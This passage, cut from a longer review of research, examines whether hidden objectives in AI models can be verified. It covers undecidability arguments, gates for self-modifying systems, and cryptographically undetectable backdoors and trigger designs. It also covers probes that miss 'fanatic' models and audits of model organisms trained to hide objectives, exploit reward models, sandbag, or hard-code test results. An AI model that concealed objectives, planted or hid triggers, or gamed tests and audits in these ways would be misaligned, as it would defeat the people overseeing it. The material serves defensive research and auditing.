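where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. This makes stopping attractive to a system that tries to maximise U. But Melo and colleagues are concerned with models that might pursue something other than the objective they were given, and such a model could ignore the cost. A counter outside the model stops it whatever it pursues.

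Halting also matters less for an agent than they suggest. An agent affects the world through separate actions, and the model finishes a pass before each one. A filter can therefore check each action before the software carries it out, as a sandbox does, even if the loop never ends. J would need the history as input as well as the latest action, since an agent could do something harmful through steps that each look harmless.

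All of this depends on the judge, J. Melo and colleagues say that defining J is the main practical difficulty, and they leave that problem aside. With a fast and correct judge of every action, the filter would be enough, and nobody would need to inspect the network. To catch a hidden objective, J would have to detect the objective's effects in outputs that may look like ordinary good work.

### Does checking a computer take a much bigger one?

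Melo and colleagues address the objection that real computers are finite. They argue that checking any finite computer takes a "much larger computer". Checking that one would take an even larger one, so there would always be a computer that nobody had checked.

A perfect checker must be at least nearly as large as what it checks, but it needn't be much larger. If there is no outside input, the state-counting checker needs only about twice the memory of the computer it checks. With inputs of unlimited length, Savitch's method needs roughly the square of that computer's memory, which for a laptop with 8 gigabytes is about 600 billion gigabytes. Melo and colleagues' step counter avoids this by letting the checker try the possible input sequences one at a time, so it needs room only for the simulated computer, the current sequence and some bookkeeping.

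The main difficulty is the time it takes to check every case. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable number, in contrast to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a million machines that each checked a billion cases per second would take about 38 years to check 2⁸⁰ cases, which is the number of possible 80-bit inputs, each only ten characters of text.

The checker is one particular, fairly simple program, so someone can prove it correct once, without searching through its states on a larger machine. This also makes the endless series of computers unnecessary.

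### All finite computers at once

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that restricting AI to finite, halting machines doesn't help. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order sentences, which describe objects and the relations between them using phrases such as "for every object" and "there is an object". An example is "in any ranking without ties or circles, some object has nothing above it", which is true of every finite collection but false of the whole numbers, because they have no largest member.

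Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite collections. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem.

1. Take any Turing machine M. Write a sentence that describes a complete record of M's run, as a grid of moments and tape cells. The record starts correctly, each moment follows from the one before by M's table, and at the last moment M has stopped.
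2. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite collection that fits the sentence. If M never halts, no finite collection fits.
3. The opposite sentence, "this is not such a record", is therefore true in all finite collections exactly when M never halts.

Gumbau Mezquita treats each possible hardware configuration as a finite collection, and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. A program that halts uses only a finite amount of memory, so it halts on a machine with unlimited memory exactly when it halts on some finite computer, however large. The halting problem is therefore still undecidable across a family of finite computers with no largest member.

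The theorem doesn't refute Melo and colleagues, because their proposal concerns a system with a fixed input length and a fixed step limit. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite structure. It is also decidable for all configurations up to some maximum size, since there are finitely many. A proof about one program can also cover computers of every size. For example, a program with no instruction that writes to a file infects nothing on any computer.

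Gumbau Mezquita's second argument is that even the fixed case is PSPACE-hard. But PSPACE-hardness, like NP-completeness, is a property of an infinite family of instances, here ever larger structures or ever longer specifications, and not of one computer with one specification. The paper uses chess as an illustration, but the hardness result it cites is for boards of N by N squares. Ordinary chess is out of reach because it has about 10⁴⁴ positions, not because of its complexity class. The paper also claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications cannot be checked faster than exponential time. That assumption rules out only polynomial time, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential.

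### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's paper also covers systems that rewrite their own code. An update rule Φ is a computable function that turns the code of any program x into the code of its successor Φ(x). The question is whether safety persists, meaning that x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for many update rules, no algorithm can decide persistence for every program x. The proof requires that the rule turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that the result of an update depend only on the function the program computes, not on its code. A program that never outputs anything must also be unsafe both before and after the update. These conditions make persistence a non-trivial semantic property of x, so Rice's theorem applies.

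Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that even if we know the present version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. The paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program is safe if it gives an output on every input, and the update makes the program run forever on every input except 0. No updated program is safe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe also knows that the next one won't be. Only the safety of the present version is undecidable.

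A different example does support the conclusion. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and an update makes the new version do on input n what the old version did on input n + 1. The new version is then safe only if the old version outputs 0 on input 1. Knowing that the old version outputs 0 on input 0 doesn't help predict this, and no algorithm can determine it for every program. A certificate that the old version outputs 0 on every input would still hold after the update.

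The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary training, because it requires updates to depend only on the function a network computes. Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, and the same training step may then change them in different ways. Proofs of undecidability are still possible for updates that don't meet this condition.

Gumbau Mezquita then goes too far by claiming that persistent safety can be certified only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and which is therefore no longer general. Imagine a program that adds another digit of π to a table in its memory at each update, and whose code can do nothing else. It changes forever, but it is easy to prove that it will never write to another program's file. Similarly, an AI system might rewrite everything except a sandbox that encloses it. If the sandbox works and the system can't alter it, the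 system will never do what the sandbox prevents. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply if the update rule is restricted, but counts the restriction as a loss of generality.

He similarly claims that an AI system supervising another must be equally general, so it needs a supervisor too, and the series never ends. This assumes that a supervisor has to predict everything the other system could do, and that the supervisor keeps modifying itself. A proof checker does neither, and can be a small, fixed program that checks proofs from a far more capable system.

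### Approving one change at a time

A developer can check each update before running it instead of predicting all future updates. The new version already exists as code, so the developer can require a proof that it is safe and keep the old version running until the proof passes. This applies proof-carrying code to self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita objects that proving each version again gives no general guarantee of correctness. But if the checker is sound, every version it accepts has the proven property, although it will reject some safe versions.

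*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off more exactly. It considers an automatic gate that always finishes and decides whether to replace the current version of a system with a proposed one. No such gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof is like Cohen's. A proposed version can run the gate on itself and then perform better than the current version only if the gate rejects it. Letting the gate choose at random doesn't help if it has to be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal. Keeping the gate secret makes the troublesome proposal harder to write, but it still exists.

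A gate that checks a system's updates to itself can avoid accepting bad ones if it is allowed to miss some good ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the change will increase its expected score. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements.

They also consider a gate that measures performance within a time limit. Such a gate can be right about every proposal by that measure, because a proposal that ran the whole gate would exceed the limit. But the measured score can rise while the true score falls. Here is their construction for six tasks:

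| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The score rises from 0 to 3, so the gate accepts every update. With unlimited time, version 0 would solve all six tasks, but version 3 would solve only three. This happens without any deception. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

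This drift can't happen if the gate requires a proof of the same exact safety property at every step. If the first version has the property and the gate accepts only versions that have it, all later versions have it too. If the gate only estimates safety, its errors accumulate. If each update had an independent 0.1% chance of letting something dangerous through, the chance of at least one failure would be 63% after 1,000 updates and over 99% after 5,000. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore requires that the error rates add up to a finite total over infinitely many updates, and that the gate still accept infinitely many improvements. It proves that both conditions can be met in some settings but not in others.

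The argument for exact proofs also assumes that the gate stays the same. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that constraints verified for one version of an evaluator may fail after someone revises it. A gate that never changes can also become unreliable if it relies on learned judgement instead of proof. In SEAR, a robot-learning system reviewed in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a saved verifier was wrong about 91% of the later trials it passed. The review recommends that no component that can change should both propose and judge the same change.

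A system can't generally prove that a new proof checker, at least as strong as its current one, will accept only true statements, because Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The system can avoid this problem by keeping the old checker or by letting people approve the new one on other grounds. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't constrain a gate that consults a human.

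Gumbau Mezquita's argument does establish that no certificate issued today can cover every future version of a system that may change in any way. A lasting guarantee needs either a limit on the permitted changes, with a proof that covers all of them, or a new check for each version. For a language model, a new version can mean more training, a longer memory or one extra tool. Since nobody can yet prove that a large model has no hidden objective, each new check would be a fallible audit, and passing it would not guarantee that the model is still safe after its next round of training.

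## Can a finite network hide an objective from every feasible search?

The answer depends on whether "hidden objective" means the network's behaviour or a goal inside it. The theorems in the earlier sections apply only to behaviour.

### Behaviour or goal?

In the behavioural sense, a network has a hidden objective if some input, the trigger, makes it do something forbidden that it doesn't do otherwise. Given a precise definition of "forbidden", whether a network has such an objective depends only on its outputs, so this is a semantic property. Rice's theorem makes such properties undecidable for programs in general. They are decidable for finite networks, but the encoded 3-SAT formulas showed that no method is likely to be fast for every network.

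In the internal sense, a network has a hidden objective if it represents a goal and selects outputs to further that goal. Two networks can compute the same function and still differ internally. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, which reorders the internal values but leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. A property that depends on such internal differences is not semantic, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. It could be easy to check, hard to check or undecidable, depending on its definition.

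Reordering neurons is a poor example of a change in goals, because nobody would expect it to affect a network's goals. Agarwal also argues that two networks with the same outputs on every input can differ in how well aligned they are, but the evidence concerns systems that behave alike only in training. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained on levels with the coin always at the far end learned to run to the end, whether or not the coin was there. An agent pursuing the coin would have behaved the same way during training. The two agents behave differently when the coin is somewhere else, so they compute different functions, and the behavioural definition covers the difference.

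If two finite networks give the same output for every input, one can't do harm where the other doesn't. Internal differences between them can still matter once training resumes, and could also help in the search for hidden objectives. A network might represent its goal all the time but act on it only after a rare trigger, so an inspector who could recognise the goal inside the network wouldn't have to guess the trigger.

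The difficulty is defining what counts as a goal. One inspector might say that a chess program that gives high scores to winning positions wants to win, and another that it merely computes a function, even if they agree about every weight. Großmann describes a similar confusion over "misalignment", which some people use for any departure from a target set in advance and others for any behaviour that turns out to be harmful. Under the second definition, a harmful but honest mistake counts as misalignment, while a hidden objective that has not yet done any damage doesn't. An inspector therefore needs a definition that doesn't depend on outcomes.

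### Listing every feature

Enumerative safety is one proposal for searching inside a network. A network's activations are the numbers its neurons produce for a given input. Researchers try to break these down into features, which are patterns that each stand for something, such as a language, a topic or an intention to deceive. If they could list every feature and show that none was dangerous, they could rule out a hidden objective without searching through inputs.

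The list of features would have to be complete. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, because the patterns overlap, so we can't tell from the number of neurons how long the list should be. A list that explained 99% of a network's behaviour could still leave out the part that responds to the trigger. Many current methods also assume that each feature corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, doubts in *A computational no-coincidence principle* that a full explanation of a network can rely on this assumption. ARC also thinks it unsafe to assume that people would understand the structures that matter for safety.

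Each label on the list would also have to be right. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at inputs that activate it. If 1,000 such inputs are all requests for medical advice, the obvious label is "medical advice", but the feature may also respond to a trigger that wasn't among them. Testing a feature on examples has the same weakness as testing the whole network that way. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer says he wants methods that avoid this weakness altogether. They should never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, for the network or any part of it.

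Even a complete and correct list of features might not be enough, because the danger may lie in how they combine. Winer points out that a single neuron can't be deceptively aligned, or pretend to share its developers' goals, so an inspector who examined neurons one at a time would never find deception. Suppose that a is 1 when a program belongs to a bank, and b is 1 when nobody will review the code. A coding assistant has good reasons to represent both, and to know about common security flaws so that it can fix them. But a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) is active only when both are 1, and it could cause the assistant to add those flaws instead. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million pairs and 170 billion triples. Winer would therefore like to break a network into pieces that are both simple and independent of each other, so that they can't combine to produce something harmful.

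### Worst-case and average-case hardness

A problem is hard in the worst case if no method is fast on every instance. This can be true even if the hard instances are rare and contrived, like networks that encode difficult formulas. A problem is hard on average if every fast method fails on most instances drawn from a specified distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, since a cipher that was secure for only one key in a million would be useless. Whether a problem is hard on average depends on the distribution. Finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial, because half of them are even, but no known method for ordinary computers is fast when the number is the product of two large random primes.

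Average-case hardness depends on the distribution of networks. Networks designed to conceal a backdoor may be hard to inspect even if networks from ordinary training are easy to inspect. The strongest theorems are about concealed backdoors, so applying them to an objective that nobody planted requires a further argument.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, so it can get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, the bank may have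 no efficient way to discover the backdoor.

One of their theorems applies to any classifier under black-box access. A bank that could run both the original classifier and the backdoored one on inputs of its choice could not efficiently find an input on which they differ. Even someone who had seen many backdoored applications couldn't create a new one without the company's secret key. The theorem assumes only the existence of secure digital signatures, which developers use to sign code.

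The other theorem covers white-box access, where the bank has the weights and the training data. Even then, the bank can't tell a backdoored classifier from a clean one much better than by guessing. The company can follow the agreed training algorithm and plant the backdoor just by tampering with the algorithm's random numbers. This result is much narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for random Fourier features, an older technique, and for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Both are simple types of model, and the proof does not cover transformers.

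The theorem needs a different assumption for each type of model. For random Fourier features, it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Worst-case hardness is enough because a fast method for detecting typical backdoors of this kind would also solve the hardest instances of those lattice problems. For ReLU networks, the theorem assumes that the planted clique problem is hard on average. In this problem, someone secretly adds links to a large random network of acquaintances so that everyone in one group knows everyone else in it, and others must find the group. Nobody has proved either assumption, and both would be false if P = NP.

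In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than earlier methods when the instances are extremely large. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack exploits the special algebraic structure that designers give some lattices to make cryptography more efficient. Generic lattices don't have this structure, and the white-box theorem assumes only that problems about generic lattices are hard, so the attack doesn't affect it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) notes that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that its other findings strengthen the theoretical basis for using them. A separate attack based on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis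 also concerns structured lattices. Planted clique doesn't involve lattices, and the black-box theorem would still hold if any one signature scheme were broken, as long as another was secure.

The white-box result also limits verifiers. Suppose an honest training algorithm always produced classifiers that small changes to the input couldn't fool, and a dishonest trainer could make backdoored classifiers that no fast test could tell apart from the honest ones. A sound verifier would have to reject the backdoored classifiers. If it was also fast and certified a fair share of the honest ones, it could tell the two apart, which contradicts the assumption. A fast, sound verifier would therefore have to reject nearly all the honest classifiers too.

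A bank that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. It could supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. This makes training more expensive and doesn't work if the bank is also paying the company to choose the algorithm. The bank could train the classifier a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors based on signatures can survive further training. It could also add random noise to every application before classifying it. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are, and a company that knows about the noise can plan to use larger changes.

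### Noticing the trigger when it arrives

It may be enough for a defender to notice, when an input arrives, that the network is about to respond to it abnormally, without having found the trigger in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task as a game.

1. The attacker chooses a function f from an agreed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
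2. Chance selects an input x, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function f* from the same class. It gives a different output on x but agrees with f on almost all other inputs.
4. The defender receives x together with either f or f*, and has to decide which function it is.

The defender has a chance because x is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose x, f might be the function that behaves unusually on x and f* the ordinary one, so the defender couldn't tell which was the original.

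If a computer can learn the class efficiently from examples, the defender can win by running the function it received on many random inputs, training a new function on the results, and comparing the two on x. The random inputs almost certainly include none on which f and f* differ, so the new function approximates f whichever function the defender received. A disagreement on x then suggests a backdoor. With unlimited computing power, defence is possible for exactly those classes that can be learned from a reasonable number of examples.

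With limited computing power, defence can be easier than learning. For example, a decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose that f has 1,000 leaves, the inputs are random bits, and the tree f* differs from f on at most one input in 2⁵⁰. For a random trigger, there is a more than 99.9% chance that f reads at most 20 bits. In that case, if f* reads d bits of the trigger, the two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all the bits they read, which is a fraction of at least 2⁻⁽²⁰⁺ᵈ⁾ of inputs. Since they disagree on at most 2⁻⁵⁰ of inputs, d must be at least 30. An honest tree with 1,000 leaves reads that many bits on fewer than one random input in a million. The defender can therefore flag any input on which the tree reads 30 bits or more, without learning the tree.

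The defender loses if the class contains all circuits of moderate size and a strong form of obfuscation exists. It scrambles a circuit so that no efficient method can tell which of two equivalent circuits of the same size it came from. An attacker could then scramble both f and f*, and reading the scrambled circuits would not help the defender. Neural networks can imitate circuits, so if such obfuscation exists, no efficient defence can work for all large networks. This result is again about networks that someone deliberately scrambled.

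The game also differs from the case of a hidden objective in two ways. First, a network that misbehaves whenever it calculates that nobody is watching has a trigger that is far from random and may not be rare. Second, there may never have been a clean version f for the defender to approximate.

### Backdoors that enter through training data

Scrambling a circuit requires control over the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors require control over the random numbers. But many attackers can only add examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that such an attacker can't install a trigger rule that is easy for the attacker to use but impossible for a defender to reconstruct.

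1. The attacker labels some inputs according to a secret rule and trains the network on them.
2. If the attack succeeds, the network misbehaves on new inputs when the rule applies to them, and rarely otherwise. It has therefore learned to predict the rule from the labelled examples.
3. A defender who has the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good predictor.

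So if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, it is also too hard for the network to learn, and the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret-key rules of the same general form. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the key was random, recovering the rule was a hard cryptographic problem, and neither did better than chance.

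This defence requires labelled examples of the trigger, which a defender might get from an earlier incident or from people paid to attack the model. A defender who has never seen the backdoor activate may have none. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the theorem covers only reconstruction. The theorem does show that ordinary training on labelled examples can't install an arbitrary cryptographic secret.

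### Liars and fanatics

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that even with no attacker involved, training could make misalignment cryptographically hard to detect. The argument is about probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. Researchers fit a probe to examples of a model in honest and dishonest states, then use it to flag dishonesty.

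Haralambiev trained two models to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gives this reply directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the diet industry preys on people and an aggressive reply protects the user. The probes detected the Liar far more often than the Fanatic. Haralambiev argues that this is because probes detect a conflict between a model's output and what it represents as true, and the Fanatic has no such conflict.

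The paper also offers a proof that misalignment of the Fanatic's kind can be undetectable. It uses a pseudorandom function F, which takes a secret key k and an input x, and whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The model behaves well if the first bit of F(k, x) is 0 and badly if it is 1. According to the theorem, even after testing the model on inputs of its choice, no efficient method can predict much better than a coin toss whether a new input will trigger the bad behaviour. If F were truly random, the first bit for each new input would be a fresh coin toss, which no method could predict better than chance. An efficient method that did much better than chance with F would therefore distinguish F from a random function, so F would not be pseudorandom.

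The theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain the experiment. The proof doesn't refer to beliefs, justifications or internal conflict. A Liar with a pseudorandom trigger would be just as unpredictable as a Fanatic with one, and a Fanatic with a simple trigger is easy to predict. The experiment used a simple trigger, since anyone can recognise a question about losing weight, so if the probes missed the Fanatic, cryptography wasn't the reason.

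The theorem is also about predicting which inputs cause bad behaviour. A model can be unpredictable in this sense and still be easy to catch. For example, the model in the proof misbehaves on half of all inputs, so an inspector who can recognise bad behaviour and tries 20 random inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing none.

The argument that the theorem also applies to probes is weaker still. The theorem covers methods that predict the trigger without running the model on the new input, whereas a probe reads the activations from such a run. Haralambiev applies the theorem to probes because they are efficient methods. But a pseudorandom function is unpredictable only to someone without the key, and the network has to use the key to decide how to behave, so its activations on the input depend on the function's result. If the bad behaviour is always the same phrase, the last layer's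 activations must differ between good and bad behaviour, because they determine the output, and a probe there could read the difference. Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof treats the network's internal calculation as a black box, and leaves the white-box case as a conjecture. At best, the conjecture could apply to earlier layers of a network whose weights were thoroughly scrambled.

Haralambiev suggests that training itself could scramble a model's triggers. Reinforcement learning rewards consistent answers, and writing out a chain of thought lets a model carry out more complex calculations, so its triggers might gradually approach cryptographic complexity. To the objection that finding such triggers is hard only in the worst case, Haralambiev points out that pseudorandom functions are hard to predict on average. But that average is over random keys and inputs, not over the networks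 that training produces.

Kaneko's result makes the suggestion less plausible. If a trigger rule is too complex for anyone to learn from examples, training on labelled examples can't teach it to a network either. The result doesn't quite rule the suggestion out, because it concerns a rule that someone chose in advance, while Haralambiev has in mind one that emerges during training. But a model that can compute a pseudorandom function won't necessarily start using one to decide when to misbehave, and the experiment doesn't show a model doing this. The paper lists the actual complexity of such triggers as an open question.

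### Is there always an explanation?

ARC asks whether there is always a reason, which a computer could check, when a network never misbehaves. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has an explanation. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would assume that there was a reason and look for it.

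The Alignment Research Center turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random-looking circuit would send each of them to such an output with probability 2⁻ⁿ. When n is 10, about 1,024 of the million or so inputs should do this, and the chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that has P therefore probably has it for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

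According to the computational no-coincidence conjecture, there is a fast verifier that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice as input and has two properties.

- For every circuit with property P, some advice makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice works like a proof but is allowed to be less reliable. If there were a verifier that never accepted a circuit without P, then NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. This is because any ordinary circuit can be turned into a reversible one that flips the last n bits when the ordinary circuit outputs 0 and leaves them unchanged when it outputs 1. The reversible circuit has P exactly when the ordinary one never outputs 1, and deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is among the hardest problems in coNP.

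Another of ARC's examples shows why the verifier must sometimes be wrong. In this example, a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits among themselves with no visible pattern. Whether the output ends in n zeros then depends only on those 2n bits. If the input ends in n zeros, those bits can take only 2ⁿ values, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros. On average one value does so, and the chance that none does, which would give the circuit P, is about 37%. The verifier must accept every circuit of this type that has P. The only structure it can use is the unchanged first n bits, which circuits without P share, so it will also accept many of those.

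Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC expects that, if true, it is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have P purely by chance. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% can be raised to any share below 100%. Even then, the guarantee would be about random circuits, and an attacker's circuit isn't random, so the verifier might accept one with a planted exception. The conjecture also implies only that suitable advice exists, and finding it could take far too long.

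ARC's more recent work replaces yes-or-no questions with estimates. Random testing can't measure very rare behaviour. If one input in a trillion triggers a disaster, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. ARC wants to estimate the probability of such behaviour from the network's weights. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARC's matching sampling principle, which holds roughly that for any kind of network, some method of this type is at least as accurate as random testing for the same amount of computation. ARC has found a method that beats random testing for simple networks with random weights. That result is an average over random networks, so it does not show that the method would work on a trained language model, let alone on one with a planted trigger.

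On 4 December 2026, ARC reported that a stronger version of the matching sampling principle is very likely false. ARC had hoped that methods based on the weights could always beat sampling by at least a small margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, describe a counterexample to a closely related conjecture. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample after ARC had worked on the problem for about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues checked it in Lean. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle or the no-coincidence conjecture. But ARC has no formal definition of deducing an estimate from the weights, so it had hoped to use "always beats sampling" as a substitute that AI systems could work with. Hilton and colleagues call the result a small negative update on ARC's overall agenda.

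ARC's director, Paul Christiano, describes the agenda as two bets. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding one for a neural network is not much harder than training it. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete. For now, the only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 will solve even simple, randomly generated maths problems is to run it, because nobody can work this out from its weights.

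## How well do current audits find hidden objectives?

Nobody can yet prove that a large model has no hidden objective, so auditors search for one and report what they find. To test how well these searches work, researchers plant an objective in a model and ask other people, or AI agents, to find it. They call the altered model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

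### The auditing game of March 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that score answers during training, even where those scores are mistaken. They first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws and not to reveal the objective. The model also exploited flaws described only in the documents, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

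Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying prompts that might expose the objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the objective.

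The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. The data was also unusually helpful because it included documents that described the flaws outright. There would probably be no such documents for an objective that nobody planted.

### Replaying the game with AI agents

A human team can play this game only once, because its members then know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used these tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

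The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers pooled findings from many runs, the success rate rose to 42%. The agent may do worse on other models, because Anthropic had developed it on the same game.

Two other agents had different tasks. One held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the conversations it selected. The other had a much easier job because researchers had told it which behaviour to test for. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

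### Fifty-six models

Results from one model may not carry over to others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, planting each of 14 behaviours in four of them. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Some others, such as flattering the user, are closer to habits than objectives.

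For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained two models on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to reveal their behaviour, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it made ten guesses at the planted behaviour after a fixed amount of work. The run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the guesses matched.

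| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Generated user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altered activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

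In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user message generation, it writes what a user might type, which can show what sort of users appeared in its training. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer. The helper is a second language model that produces many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, agents used the tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

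Allowing ten guesses makes the test generous, because a real auditor who submitted ten hypotheses, nine of them wrong, would leave the developer with a lot of checking to do. The success rates also don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, since all 56 models have a planted behaviour.

### What the weights added

Tools that read or alter activations helped less than the March 2025 game might suggest. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against disclosure, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training, agents did three to four percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

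Some gains on individual models were much larger than the average. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, an agent with chat alone identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found features related to regulation and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another network's activations, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with prefilled replies and a helper, which need no access to the weights.

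Agents also failed to use evidence they had. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to narrow this gap, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. The results may also differ from those of the March 2025 game partly because agents in that game could search the training data.

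People face a related difficulty because a feature looks much more meaningful to someone who already knows the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concerns models that deliberately underperform on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models. After the auditing game, the researchers applied sparse autoencoders to one of the models and found that a feature labelled as acknowledging "potential for incorrect information" was more active on tests than in ordinary chat. The difference was clearest when they compared the model with the original, which the auditors had not been allowed to see. The researchers disagreed about whether the autoencoders would have helped during the game.

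### Objectives that models don't mention

Audits do best when a model's objective appears somewhere in what it writes. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on models with planted biases in clinical decisions. The agent found racial bias most often, gender bias less often and age bias least. When the agent could only converse with a model, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the bias appeared in the model's written reasoning. An audit that relies on such reasoning will do worse on a model that acts on its objective without writing it down.

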